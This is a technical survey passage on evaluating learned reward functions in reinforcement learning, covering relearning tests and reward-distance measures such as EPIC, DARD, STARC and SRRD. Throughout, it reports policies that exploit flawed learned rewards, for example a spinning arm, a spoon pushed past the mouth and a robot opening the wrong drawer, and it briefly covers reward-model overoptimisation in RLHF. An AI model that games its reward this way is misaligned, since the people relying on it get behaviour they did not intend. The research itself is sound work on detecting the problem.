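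With few runs, a large difference between two methods can still be luck. A permutation test reassigns the runs to the methods in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Three runs per method allow 20 splits, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, and no result can reach the 5% level. Five runs per method allow 252 splits and a p-value as low as 0.008. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported this value when comparing five robot policies trained on a learned reward with five trained on the true one.

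A t-test can give smaller p-values from so few runs, but it assumes that average returns are roughly normally distributed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that returns in several of their tasks had heavy tails or two peaks. They raised the number of runs from three to nine, dropped the two best and two worst, and averaged the middle five. This interquartile mean is less sensitive to one lucky run, but a method that collapses in two of nine runs can score as well as one that never collapses.

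Plotting predicted return beside true return for each run can reveal failures that an average hides. In an experiment in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), policies kept training on a frozen reward model. In one run, the predicted return rose far above any true return the agent could have earned while its true performance collapsed, but the average over all runs barely moved.

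### What one score mixes together

A policy's true return depends on the reward model, but also on the training algorithm, how well the agent explored and, in online learning, the labels collected during training. Yu and colleagues warn that these scores are sensitive to the algorithm and to randomness in the environment. A learned reward can also raise the score by making exploration easier, as the human labels did in Enduro, even if it doesn't match the true reward accurately.

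In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) distinguished a bad learned reward from a failure of the training algorithm by comparing the learned returns of two policies, one trained on the learned reward and one on the true reward. If the worse policy has the higher learned return, the learned reward is wrong. If the better policy does, the training algorithm failed to find a policy with a higher learned return.

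Their HalfCheetah results show why this matters. The policy trained on the true reward had a true return of 3,447.

| Comparisons used | True return of the learned-reward policy | Its learned return | Learned return of the true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,627 | 1,608 | 1,101 |
| 7,140 | 2,968 | 684 | 676 |
| 52,326 | 1,237 | 191 | 816 |

The reward fitted to the most comparisons produced the policy with the lowest true return, but the training algorithm was at fault. That reward gave the better policy more than four times the learned return of the policy trained on it. With 780 comparisons, the reward itself was wrong. Comparing the learned returns of two policies can't prove that a reward is right, because a third policy might earn a still higher learned return and behave badly.

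### Relearning

In online learning, the reward model changes while the policy trains. Early versions of the model learn from clips of twitching and falling, and later versions learn mostly from clips of running. The policy trains on each version in turn, so the final version only has to maintain running that the policy has already learned. A high score for that policy is therefore weak evidence that the final reward model could train a new policy from scratch.

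Relearning tests this directly: researchers freeze the final reward, train a new policy on it from random starting weights, and measure the new policy's true return. When they collect all the labels before training any policy, as with T-REX, the ordinary test is already a relearning test.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) is devoted to relearning. Ibarz and colleagues ran a similar test on Atari games in 2018, but gave it only half a page. McKinney and colleagues used a version of HalfCheetah that adds the robot's horizontal position to the state. A simulated labeller compared 50-step segments under the Bradley-Terry model, and soft actor-critic trained the policies. As in PEBBLE, the system recomputed stored rewards whenever the reward model changed.

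Every reward-learning run used 2,000 comparisons, collected over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the original policy trained between rounds, from 20,000 steps (1 million in total) to 160,000 steps (8 million in total). For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times and then trained five new policies on each frozen reward, for a total of 50 relearning runs.

Larger budgets raised the true return of the original policies but lowered that of policies retrained from scratch. Choosing a budget by the usual test, the true return of the original policy, would therefore have picked the one whose rewards were worst for retraining.

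The design also separates two sources of luck. If the standard deviation is σ_R between reward models and σ_P between policies trained on the same model, the variance of the average over R models with P policies each is

σ_R²/R + σ_P²/(RP).

Suppose the standard deviation is 1,000 points both between reward models and between policies trained on the same model. Ten reward models with five policies each then give a standard error of 346 points. Treating the 50 runs as independent would incorrectly give 200. Doubling the number of policies per model lowers the error only to 332, while doubling the number of models lowers it to 245, so extra computing time is better spent on new reward models.

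### Label coverage

McKinney and colleagues attribute the result to the range of behaviour in the labelled clips. At the 1-million-step budget, the clips in an example dataset covered the whole range of true reward. At 8 million steps, most of them showed high-reward running, because the policy had improved a great deal between rounds. Since the number of comparisons was the same, few showed how a robot gets from poor movement to good. The reward model could then overfit to fast running and give poor guidance to a new policy starting from scratch.

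This explanation is a hypothesis, because the experiment changed the training budget as well as the coverage. A direct test would be to keep the large budget, replace some clips of fast running with clips of poor movement, and check whether the new policies improve. The explanation fits the offline experiments by Kharyal and colleagues, where useful rewards for HalfCheetah came from datasets with equal numbers of trajectories in every grade.

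In a second experiment, McKinney and colleagues looked at places the original policy rarely visited. A wall with a two-cell gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. Trained policies seldom went outside, so the labels contained little information about the rewards there, and the neural network sometimes gave an outside cell a higher reward than any inside cell.

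The researchers solved for the new policy exactly, so poor exploration or a weak training algorithm could not have caused a failure. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same either way, so the usual test, which scores only those policies, would have shown no benefit from the ensemble.

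Averaging helps because separate networks tend to make different mistakes where there is no data. If their errors were independent, the error in the average of five networks would have less than half the standard deviation of one network's error, so a falsely high reward would be less likely to exceed the real ones. Averaging would not reduce a mistake that all the networks share.

The findings may not carry over to harder tasks. In another grid task, a longer training budget did not make relearning noticeably worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small task, the original policy either finds the best behaviour under the learned reward in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely. They also point out that HalfCheetah's true reward is almost a linear function of the reward model's inputs. Relearning can also fail in more complex tasks, but possibly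 for other reasons, so ensembles and shorter training may not help there.

### Low error with high regret

Collecting more labels of the same kind, or fitting them better, may not solve the problem. Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) for the result that low prediction error in a learned reward does not guarantee low regret for a policy that optimises it.

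Suppose a robot can cross a room by walking, for a true return of 1, or by diving, for a true return of 0. In the data, 999 of every 1,000 episodes are walks and one is a dive. The reward model predicts the return of walks exactly but gives a dive a return of 2. Its average error on this data is 0.002, but the policy that maximises predicted return dives every time and has a regret of 1, the largest possible.

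Dives barely affect the average error on the data, but the trained policy produces only dives. In general, the error on a policy's behaviour can be as large as the error on the data times the coverage ratio, which is 1,000 here. The offline learning guarantees described earlier avoid this outcome by assuming the ratio is small.

Tien and colleagues found the same pattern in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target. In the other two, a robot arm feeds a person or scratches an itch. The researchers varied the behaviour by replacing anywhere from none to all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They compared every pair of 324 trajectories by true return and fitted a reward model to the 52,326 comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then trained new policies for a million steps, with three seeds per task.

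| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward | Learned return, learned-reward policy | Learned return, true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In all three tasks the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher return, so the training algorithm did not cause the failures. The Reacher arm folded up and spun at high speed. Joint speed was weakly correlated with true reward in the training data, and the arm exploited this by spinning far faster than in any of the comparisons. In the feeding task, nearly all the labelled spoon movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward reducing the signed distance to the mouth rather than its absolute value, so it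 gave extra reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the Reacher policy but only slightly improved accuracy on unseen comparisons, so accuracy would have poorly predicted the size of the gain. When the researchers added errors to the labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. In the feeding task, hiding the food from the reward model cut the success rate to 4%, although a policy with the same limited view reached 99% when trained on the true reward.

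Collecting labels online did not fix the problem either. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds, each time adding ten trajectories from the latest policy to the comparisons and then updating the reward and the policy. The error on unseen comparisons stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly.

HalfCheetah was easier. With 7,140 comparisons or more, the learned and true rewards roughly agreed on which policy was better. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a number the reward model receives directly. Their data also ranged from random to expert behaviour, coverage that McKinney and colleagues found missing at large budgets. A method that passes the test on HalfCheetah may therefore still fail on a task where the reward depends on several conditions.

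### When successes and failures rise together

A policy's true score can rise while one kind of failure becomes more common. Luo and colleagues trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images against a written instruction. The initial policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the upper one in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

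The problem also appeared on a physical robot. After training in simulation, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on task completion and 8.3% for the initial policy.

Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time. It had seemed accurate because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, but most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise.

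Luo and colleagues explain the result by considering training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the initial probability of each trajectory by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the trajectory's score and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the overall average was 0.32, so both became more common and attempts that made no progress became less common.

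This rule allows a check before training that takes little work. Researchers run the initial policy, label the types of failure, and compare their average scores. The rule's predictions held in all nine of the team's main studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. The check only works if someone knows which failures to look for, so it can't replace training a policy and watching what it does.

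### Relearning tests since 2023

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found that policies trained from scratch on rewards from common methods were often far weaker than the demonstrator's, even in the environment the demonstrations came from. Older methods trained a policy fully after every change to the reward, whereas newer ones save time by training it only a little. Sapora and colleagues greatly improved retraining with reward ensembles, a more stable loss and random resets of the policy during reward learning. The resets may help because they take the agent back through unskilled behaviour while the reward can still change.

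Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a relearning test because of McKinney and colleagues' results. Their method starts from a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction from comparisons. New policies trained on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible return in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring, with three seeds per task. When the team trained the new policies for longer than the originals, the pandemic policy kept improving, but the glucose policy got worse.

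They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during reward learning. This makes sense for reproducing a known result, but a reward that works only for a fixed training time is of little use for training a stronger agent.

Language-model developers face a similar choice when they collect feedback in rounds and refit the reward model each time. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares ways to start the policy in each round. Restarting from the base model was reliable but limited how much the policy could improve. With other starting points, policies that had learned to exploit an early reward model often failed to recover.

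### When the original policy is enough

Someone who just wants a robot that runs may see no reason to retrain from scratch, since the original policy already works and they can discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this for a policy that only has to work passably in its training environment. But they argue that such a method should be described as learning a policy from preferences, with the reward as a training aid, and not as learning a reward function.

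The reply is sound if training has finished, but not if the owner later wants to train a larger network, switch algorithms or move to a different robot. Continuing to train the original policy on a frozen reward is also risky, as shown by the run in which predicted return rose sharply. Relearning is the more relevant test of a published claim that a method recovers rewards from labels, and it costs little compared with collecting human labels.

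Passing the relearning test shows only that the reward can train one kind of agent in one environment. In some tasks, a policy trained on a trivial reward can also score well, so a relearning result needs that baseline for comparison.

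## Comparing the learned reward with the true reward directly

Relearning takes a full training run for every reward model and seed, and a poor result may come from the training algorithm rather than the learned reward. A good result can also be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. Suppose a user prefers place A to place B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent following the same reward goes to C, the user's last choice.

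In a benchmark, researchers know the true reward, so they can compare the learned reward to it without training a policy. Deciding which differences matter is difficult.

### Why subtracting one reward from the other misleads

The average difference between the learned and true rewards over many steps is an unreliable measure of how well they match, because it can be large for equivalent rewards and tiny for opposite ones. Multiplying every reward by 100 can make the difference large, but it doesn't change the best policy. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for reaching an exit differ by only 0.02, but the first trains a robot to leave and the second trains it to stay.

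Potential-based shaping causes the same problem. For example, suppose an endless task has two states, A and B, and γ = ½. Every move that ends in B earns 1, including staying there, and every move that ends in A earns 0. The shaping gives B a potential of 2 and A a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| A to B | 1 | 2 | ½ |
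| B to A | 0 | −2 | −½ |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | ½ |

The two rewards differ by an average of 1 per move, which is also the difference between the best and worst moves under the original reward. Staying in A and staying in B earn the same shaped reward. The best policy is still to go to B and stay there, because leaving B brings a penalty of 2.

### How EPIC works

Gleave and colleagues call their measure EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It removes the shaping from each reward, then measures how well the results correlate. The calculation has three steps:

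1. Choose a coverage distribution, which is the collection of transitions (state, action and next state) on which to compare the rewards.
2. Convert each reward to its canonical form, which is the same for all shaped versions of a reward.
3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over the chosen transitions, and turn it into a distance.

The canonical form is

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[ γ r(s′, U, Y) − r(s, U, Y) − γ r(X, U, Y) ],

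where X and Y are states drawn independently at random, U is a random action, and E is the average over these draws. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for this move, but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. Subtracting the average therefore cancels the change. The term for s′ works the same way, and the last term removes any constant added to every reward.

In the table, the shaped reward for moving from A to B is 2. The average shaped reward is 1 for leaving A, −1 for leaving B, and 0 overall. The canonical reward is therefore 2 + ½ × (−1) − 1 − 0 = ½, the same as for the original reward.

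The last step uses the Pearson distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

A correlation of 0.92 gives a distance of √((1 − 0.92)/2) = 0.2. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so doubling a reward leaves the distance the same. In the two-state example, the raw rewards have a correlation of 0.71 and a distance of 0.38, while their canonical forms have a distance of 0.

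EPIC also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to any third reward. If the true reward takes a lot of resources to evaluate, researchers can fit a stand-in within 0.05 of it once, then compare every new reward with the stand-in. Each result will be within 0.05 of the new reward's distance to the true reward.

### The regret bound

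Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If one policy is optimal for the true reward r and another for the learned reward, the second loses at most

16 K ‖r‖ D / (1 − γ)

in true return. Here ‖r‖ measures the overall size of the true reward, and K is a coverage ratio like those in offline learning. It is the largest factor by which either policy makes a transition more common, at any time step, than it is in the coverage distribution.

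The bound is loose. If the true reward is always 1 or −1, so that its size is 1, and γ = 0.99 and K has its best possible value of 1, a distance of 0.2 gives a bound of 320. But returns lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. The theorem is useful mainly because the bound shrinks to zero as the distance does, even in an environment with different dynamics, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that matter there.

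Testing a policy in a single environment gives no such protection. Gleave and colleagues built two grid rewards, one with a path and one with a cliff, that have the same best policy when the agent always moves as intended. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for the cliff reward incurs a small penalty to stay away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, a difference that a policy trained in the grid without slipping would not reveal.

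The guarantee assumes that the task never ends. Adding a constant to every recorded reward leaves the EPIC distance at zero, but in Hopper it can change whether the robot gains by falling. The comparison can detect this only if it includes the time after a fall as further steps with zero reward.

### EPIC against trained policies

In a simple task where a point moves along a line, EPIC gave equivalent rewards a distance below 0.001. Gleave and colleagues also tested a simpler baseline that correlates whole-episode returns. It gave one equivalent pair a distance of 0.56, because the starting position was random and shaping therefore changed each episode's return by a different amount. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies on the five rewards with three seeds each would have taken over four hours.

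The team also compared hand-written rewards in HalfCheetah and Hopper, and the distances mostly matched what they expected. In Hopper, the EPIC distance between any running reward and any backflipping reward was about 0.71, the value for unrelated functions. Unlike the correlation of returns, it did not reflect that some of the pairs rewarded movement in the same direction.

A harder test used learned rewards in PointMaze, where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. The team trained one reward model by regression on step rewards, one from comparisons, and two with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy alongside the reward. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward on transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies with nine seeds in the original maze and one with the wall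 moved.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
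| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, those with small EPIC distances from the true reward trained good policies in both mazes, and those with large distances failed in both. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. The usual test, which scores those policies, would therefore have passed two rewards that were useless for training new policies. EPIC gave both rewards a large distance without any retraining.

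The gap between good and bad rewards was unusually wide. The comparison model trained on simulated labels covering five million steps, far more than people could provide. Ranking several mediocre rewards with EPIC may be harder than separating near-perfect ones from failures.

### Choosing the transitions

Mirage, the last row of the table, is a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to defeat the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot and the expert never needs to go there, so both distances are close to zero, even though a policy trained on Mirage fails completely.

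The mixture exposed the problem because it switches between random and expert actions within an episode. The expert actions often take the agent around the wall, and the random ones then take it away from the goal. The distance measured with the mixture, 0.397, is about the same as that of the state-only AIRL reward.

Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When the team confined the random policy to a small square that excluded the goal, the regression reward had a larger distance (0.705) than the second AIRL reward (0.558), even though only training on the regression reward produced a good policy. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

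It also helps to include steps from a policy trained on the learned reward, because they show the behaviour that the reward encourages. A policy trained on Mirage, for example, would visit the mirage. Anyone who has run a relearning test already has these steps.

### DARD: leaving out impossible transitions

EPIC's canonical form pairs states at random, so many of its transitions are impossible. For a household robot, computing it would require the reward for moving from the kitchen to the bedroom in one step. A written formula can give a sensible value for such a jump, but a neural network was not trained on any and may return almost any number.

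Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replace the random states with states that the agent could reach. Their measure, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a simulator or a learned model of the dynamics to draw a state Y that can follow s and a state Z that can follow s′:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[ γ r(s′, U, Z) − r(s, U, Y) − γ r(Y, U, Z) ]

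Shaping still cancels. Y and Z are usually close together, so the move from Y to Z resembles the moves in the training data, even if it is impossible. DARD then computes the Pearson distance as EPIC does.

The team tested both measures in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher. They averaged the results over five complete runs. As a sanity check, they included a reward that equaled a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. The distances below use transitions from a random policy.

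| Task | Reward | EPIC | DARD | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Noise on impossible moves | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression, also trained on impossible moves | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 |
| Bouncing Balls | Comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Noise on impossible moves | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
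| Reacher | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Regression, also trained on impossible moves | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Reacher | Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the true reward scored 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher. The two regression models show that EPIC's errors come from testing learned rewards on impossible moves they did not see in training. Policies trained on the two models were equally good, but in Bouncing Balls EPIC gave a distance of 0.690 for the model that had not seen impossible moves and 0.014 for the one that had. Wulfe and colleagues chose inputs for this task that make a network prone to errors on such moves, which partly explains the size of the effect there. Reacher used ordinary inputs, and EPIC still ranked the comparison reward as closer to the true reward than the regression reward, even though the policy trained on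 the comparison reward scored less than half as much.

DARD ranked those two rewards correctly, but their distances were close, at 0.050 and 0.064, while their returns were 82.3 and 32.8. On transitions from an expert policy, the good regression reward had a distance of 0.184, larger than the bad reward's distance on random transitions. No fixed threshold therefore separates good rewards from bad ones, and distances are comparable only within one task and one set of transitions.

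Replacing the simulator with a learned model of the dynamics hardly changed the results on random transitions. Wulfe and colleagues found in PointMaze that DARD works poorly where all nearby transitions have similar rewards. The canonical form subtracts the rewards of neighbouring transitions, and if those are almost equal, the result is mostly the reward model's noise. Wulfe and colleagues warn that robot tasks with short time steps and smooth rewards can have this problem. Hopper advances only 0.008 seconds per step, so it would be worth checking how much the reward varies between actions before using DARD there.

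### STARC: upper and lower bounds on regret

EPIC's bound measures the loss relative to the size of the individual rewards, which does not show whether the loss is serious. A loss of 1 point is serious if the returns of the best and worst policies differ by 1.1 points and negligible if they differ by 1,000. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that no bound relative to this difference holds for EPIC, and that EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. DARD has no proven regret bound, and rewards on impossible transitions can still affect it.

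Randomness in the environment is one cause of the false differences. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 2 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1, so every policy has the same expected return under both. EPIC and DARD still treat the two versions as different.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that removes this difference as well as shaping and scale. One version uses the value function V(s), the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. Its canonical form is

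C(r)(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, S′) + γ V(S′) ] − V(s),

where S′ is the random next state. The result is how much better or worse action a is than the fixed policy's usual choice, if the agent follows that policy afterwards. STARC then divides this function by its overall size, to remove scale, and measures the distance between the two results.

The STARC distance d between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove that switching from one policy to another with an equal or higher learned return lowers the true return by at most U × d times the range between the best and worst true returns, where U is a constant for the environment. They also prove that some such switch lowers it by at least L × d times that range, for another constant L. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and any other measure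 with both kinds of bound can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

Skalse and colleagues tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC, so EPIC accounted for about 61% of the variation in regret and STARC for 73%. Using absolute instead of squared values to measure size and distance raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Such choices can matter more than the canonical form, since one combination reduced EPIC's correlation to 0.052.

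These environments were small enough for the team to calculate the distances exactly. In Reacher, the team had to estimate them by sampling, using versions of the true reward that they had written by hand.

| Reward compared with the true reward | Estimated STARC distance |
|---|---|
| Shaped version | 0.90 |
| Extra reward near a second target | 1.26 |
| Random | 1.38 |
| Reversed sign | 1.71 |

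The distances are in the right order, but the shaped version should have a distance of 0 and the reversed one a distance of 2. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 1.41, and noise seems to pull every estimate towards that value. Such estimates can rank rewards, but a single estimate gives little information about regret.

STARC also takes more computation. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that estimating a value function is iterative and sometimes takes as much computation as the policy training that direct comparison is meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues consider the requirement mild, because the policy stays fixed and the method needs only samples of the dynamics, which reinforcement learning requires anyway. Both points are fair, and the amount of computation depends on the task. STARC's guarantees also apply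 to only one set of dynamics at a time, so they must be recalculated if the robot changes, whereas EPIC's bound covers different dynamics.

### Comparing rewards on sparse data

Sometimes only the rewards recorded in a dataset are available. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of starting state and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. EPIC's averages also need rewards for the other combinations, and without them the shaping no longer cancels.

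Nyanhongo and colleagues measured the effect with eight states and 1,000 random potentials, applying EPIC to the same transition each time. With complete data, the canonical reward was the same every time. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing, compared with an underlying reward of 1.

Their alternative is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which averages rewards over states that follow one another in the data, where rewards are likely to exist. This leaves some shaping, because the states that follow s differ from those that follow s′. Four more averages, which look one step further ahead, cancel it. The canonical form therefore has eight terms, compared with four for EPIC and DARD.

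In support, the team bounds the shaping that remains when data are missing, relative to the largest possible canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the bounds are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. However, the largest possible canonical reward grows with the number of terms in the formula. Multiplying each relative bound by it gives the same absolute bound, 8M/3, for SRRD and DARD. SRRD's theoretical advantage over DARD therefore comes entirely from its longer formula, and the case for preferring it depends on the experiments.

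One experiment drew separate samples from a reward and a shaped version of it, in a 20-by-20 grid and in a version of Bouncing Balls. The correct distance between the two is zero, and over 200 trials SRRD approached it with less data than the other measures. When the agent could move only to adjacent states, the data covered less than 10% of the conceivable transitions, and EPIC did little better than correlating the raw rewards. However, every pair in this experiment was equivalent, so a measure that always returned zero would have scored perfectly.

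Another experiment tested how well the measures could distinguish rewards from different agents. The team computed reward functions from each agent's behaviour, then identified the agent behind an unlabelled reward by finding the most similar labelled ones. They used seven domains, including the game StarCraft II and hospital records, with four ways of obtaining rewards in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. With StarCraft's own score as the reward, SRRD identified 76.5% of agents correctly, compared with 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC.

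Neither experiment tested how well SRRD predicts the true return of a policy trained on a learned reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues note that missing rewards are no longer a problem when the full reward function is available. In HalfCheetah, both the true formula and the reward network can score any transition, so SRRD is more relevant to recorded data than to the usual experiment.

### The trajectory alignment coefficient

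All four distances need a second reward function as a reference. People can often rank trajectories without being able to write such a function. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, therefore compare a person's ranking with the ranking that a reward gives. Their trajectory alignment coefficient is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

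σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

Suppose a person ranks four trajectories from best to worst, and the learned reward gives them returns of 9, 5, 6 and 1. Of the six possible pairs, the returns put five in the same order as the person and reverse the middle two, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the middle two had tied with returns of 5, the coefficient would be 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91. If every pair were tied, the coefficient would be 0/0, which is undefined.

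The person can also rank gambles, which test the size of the gaps between returns. Muslimani and colleagues use a driving reward that gives a safe trip 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the gamble ranks above staying parked under this reward. Anyone who would rather stay parked disagrees with the reward, even if their ranking of the three outcomes without gambles matches it.

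Multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes the coefficient. Shaping doesn't change it either in endless tasks, provided all the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the coefficient if the trajectories have different lengths, and this sensitivity is useful in tasks where falling ends the episode.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between reward functions for a small grid task in which an agent gets hungry and thirsty. When the practitioners could see the coefficient, their success rate at picking a reward that trained a good policy rose by 41%, and their reported mental workload fell by a factor of 1.5. 82% of them preferred having it.

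Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft in the simulator Lunar Lander. All of them saw an expert's choice in each of 15 pairs of clips, and the return each clip earned under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient. The team then trained policies on each participant's final reward and scored them on 125 landings.

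Rewards from the group with the coefficient produced an average success rate of 63%, compared with 20% for the group without it (p = 0.042, one-sided). The groups were very small, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The second group's results are consistent with one participant's reward almost always working and the other four participants' rewards almost never working, so one more working reward in that group would have narrowed the gap considerably. The coefficient also reduced reported workload by about 30%, but the work was still slow, with an average of 44 weight changes compared with 50 without it.

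The same paper turns the coefficient into a loss for training reward models. It replaces the count of agreements and disagreements with a smooth function that limits how much a single wrong label can add to the loss. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. On Lunar Lander, Reacher and Hopper, models trained this way matched or beat those trained with the usual loss. After such training, the coefficient is a fair check only on comparisons the model has not seen.

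Even then, a high coefficient, like high accuracy on held-out comparisons, gives little information about behaviour that none of the ranked trajectories contain. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus one. The Reacher reward that Tien and colleagues fitted would have had a coefficient of about 0.93, but the policy trained on it usually missed the target.

### Which measure to use

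No measure has become standard, and Kharyal and colleagues write that reward evaluation "is not well defined in the literature". The choice of measure depends mostly on what the researcher can calculate.

| Measure | Requires | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | both rewards, even for impossible moves | hand-written rewards; dynamics that may change | learned rewards are unreliable on impossible moves |
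| DARD | both rewards and a simulator or model | learned rewards with fixed dynamics | noisy when nearby moves earn similar rewards |
| STARC | both rewards, samples of the dynamics and a value function | small tasks; proofs about regret | more computation; poor estimates of size in continuous tasks |
| SRRD | recorded transitions with both rewards | datasets that cover few transitions | little evidence that it predicts a policy's return |
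| Trajectory alignment coefficient | a person's rankings | tasks with no true reward | tests only the ranked trajectories |

DARD is a sensible first choice for a learned reward in a simulator if rewards differ enough between nearby moves. It works best as a quick filter before relearning. A large distance on broad data is a reason to look for the fault before starting a training run. A small distance does not rule out a case like Mirage.

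Outside benchmarks, researchers usually have no true reward to compare a learned reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest two substitutes. Benchmark makers could fit a reference reward to a very large set of human labels, then use it to judge methods that learn from fewer labels. Researchers could also measure the distances between reward models from different methods and place more trust in those that are close together.

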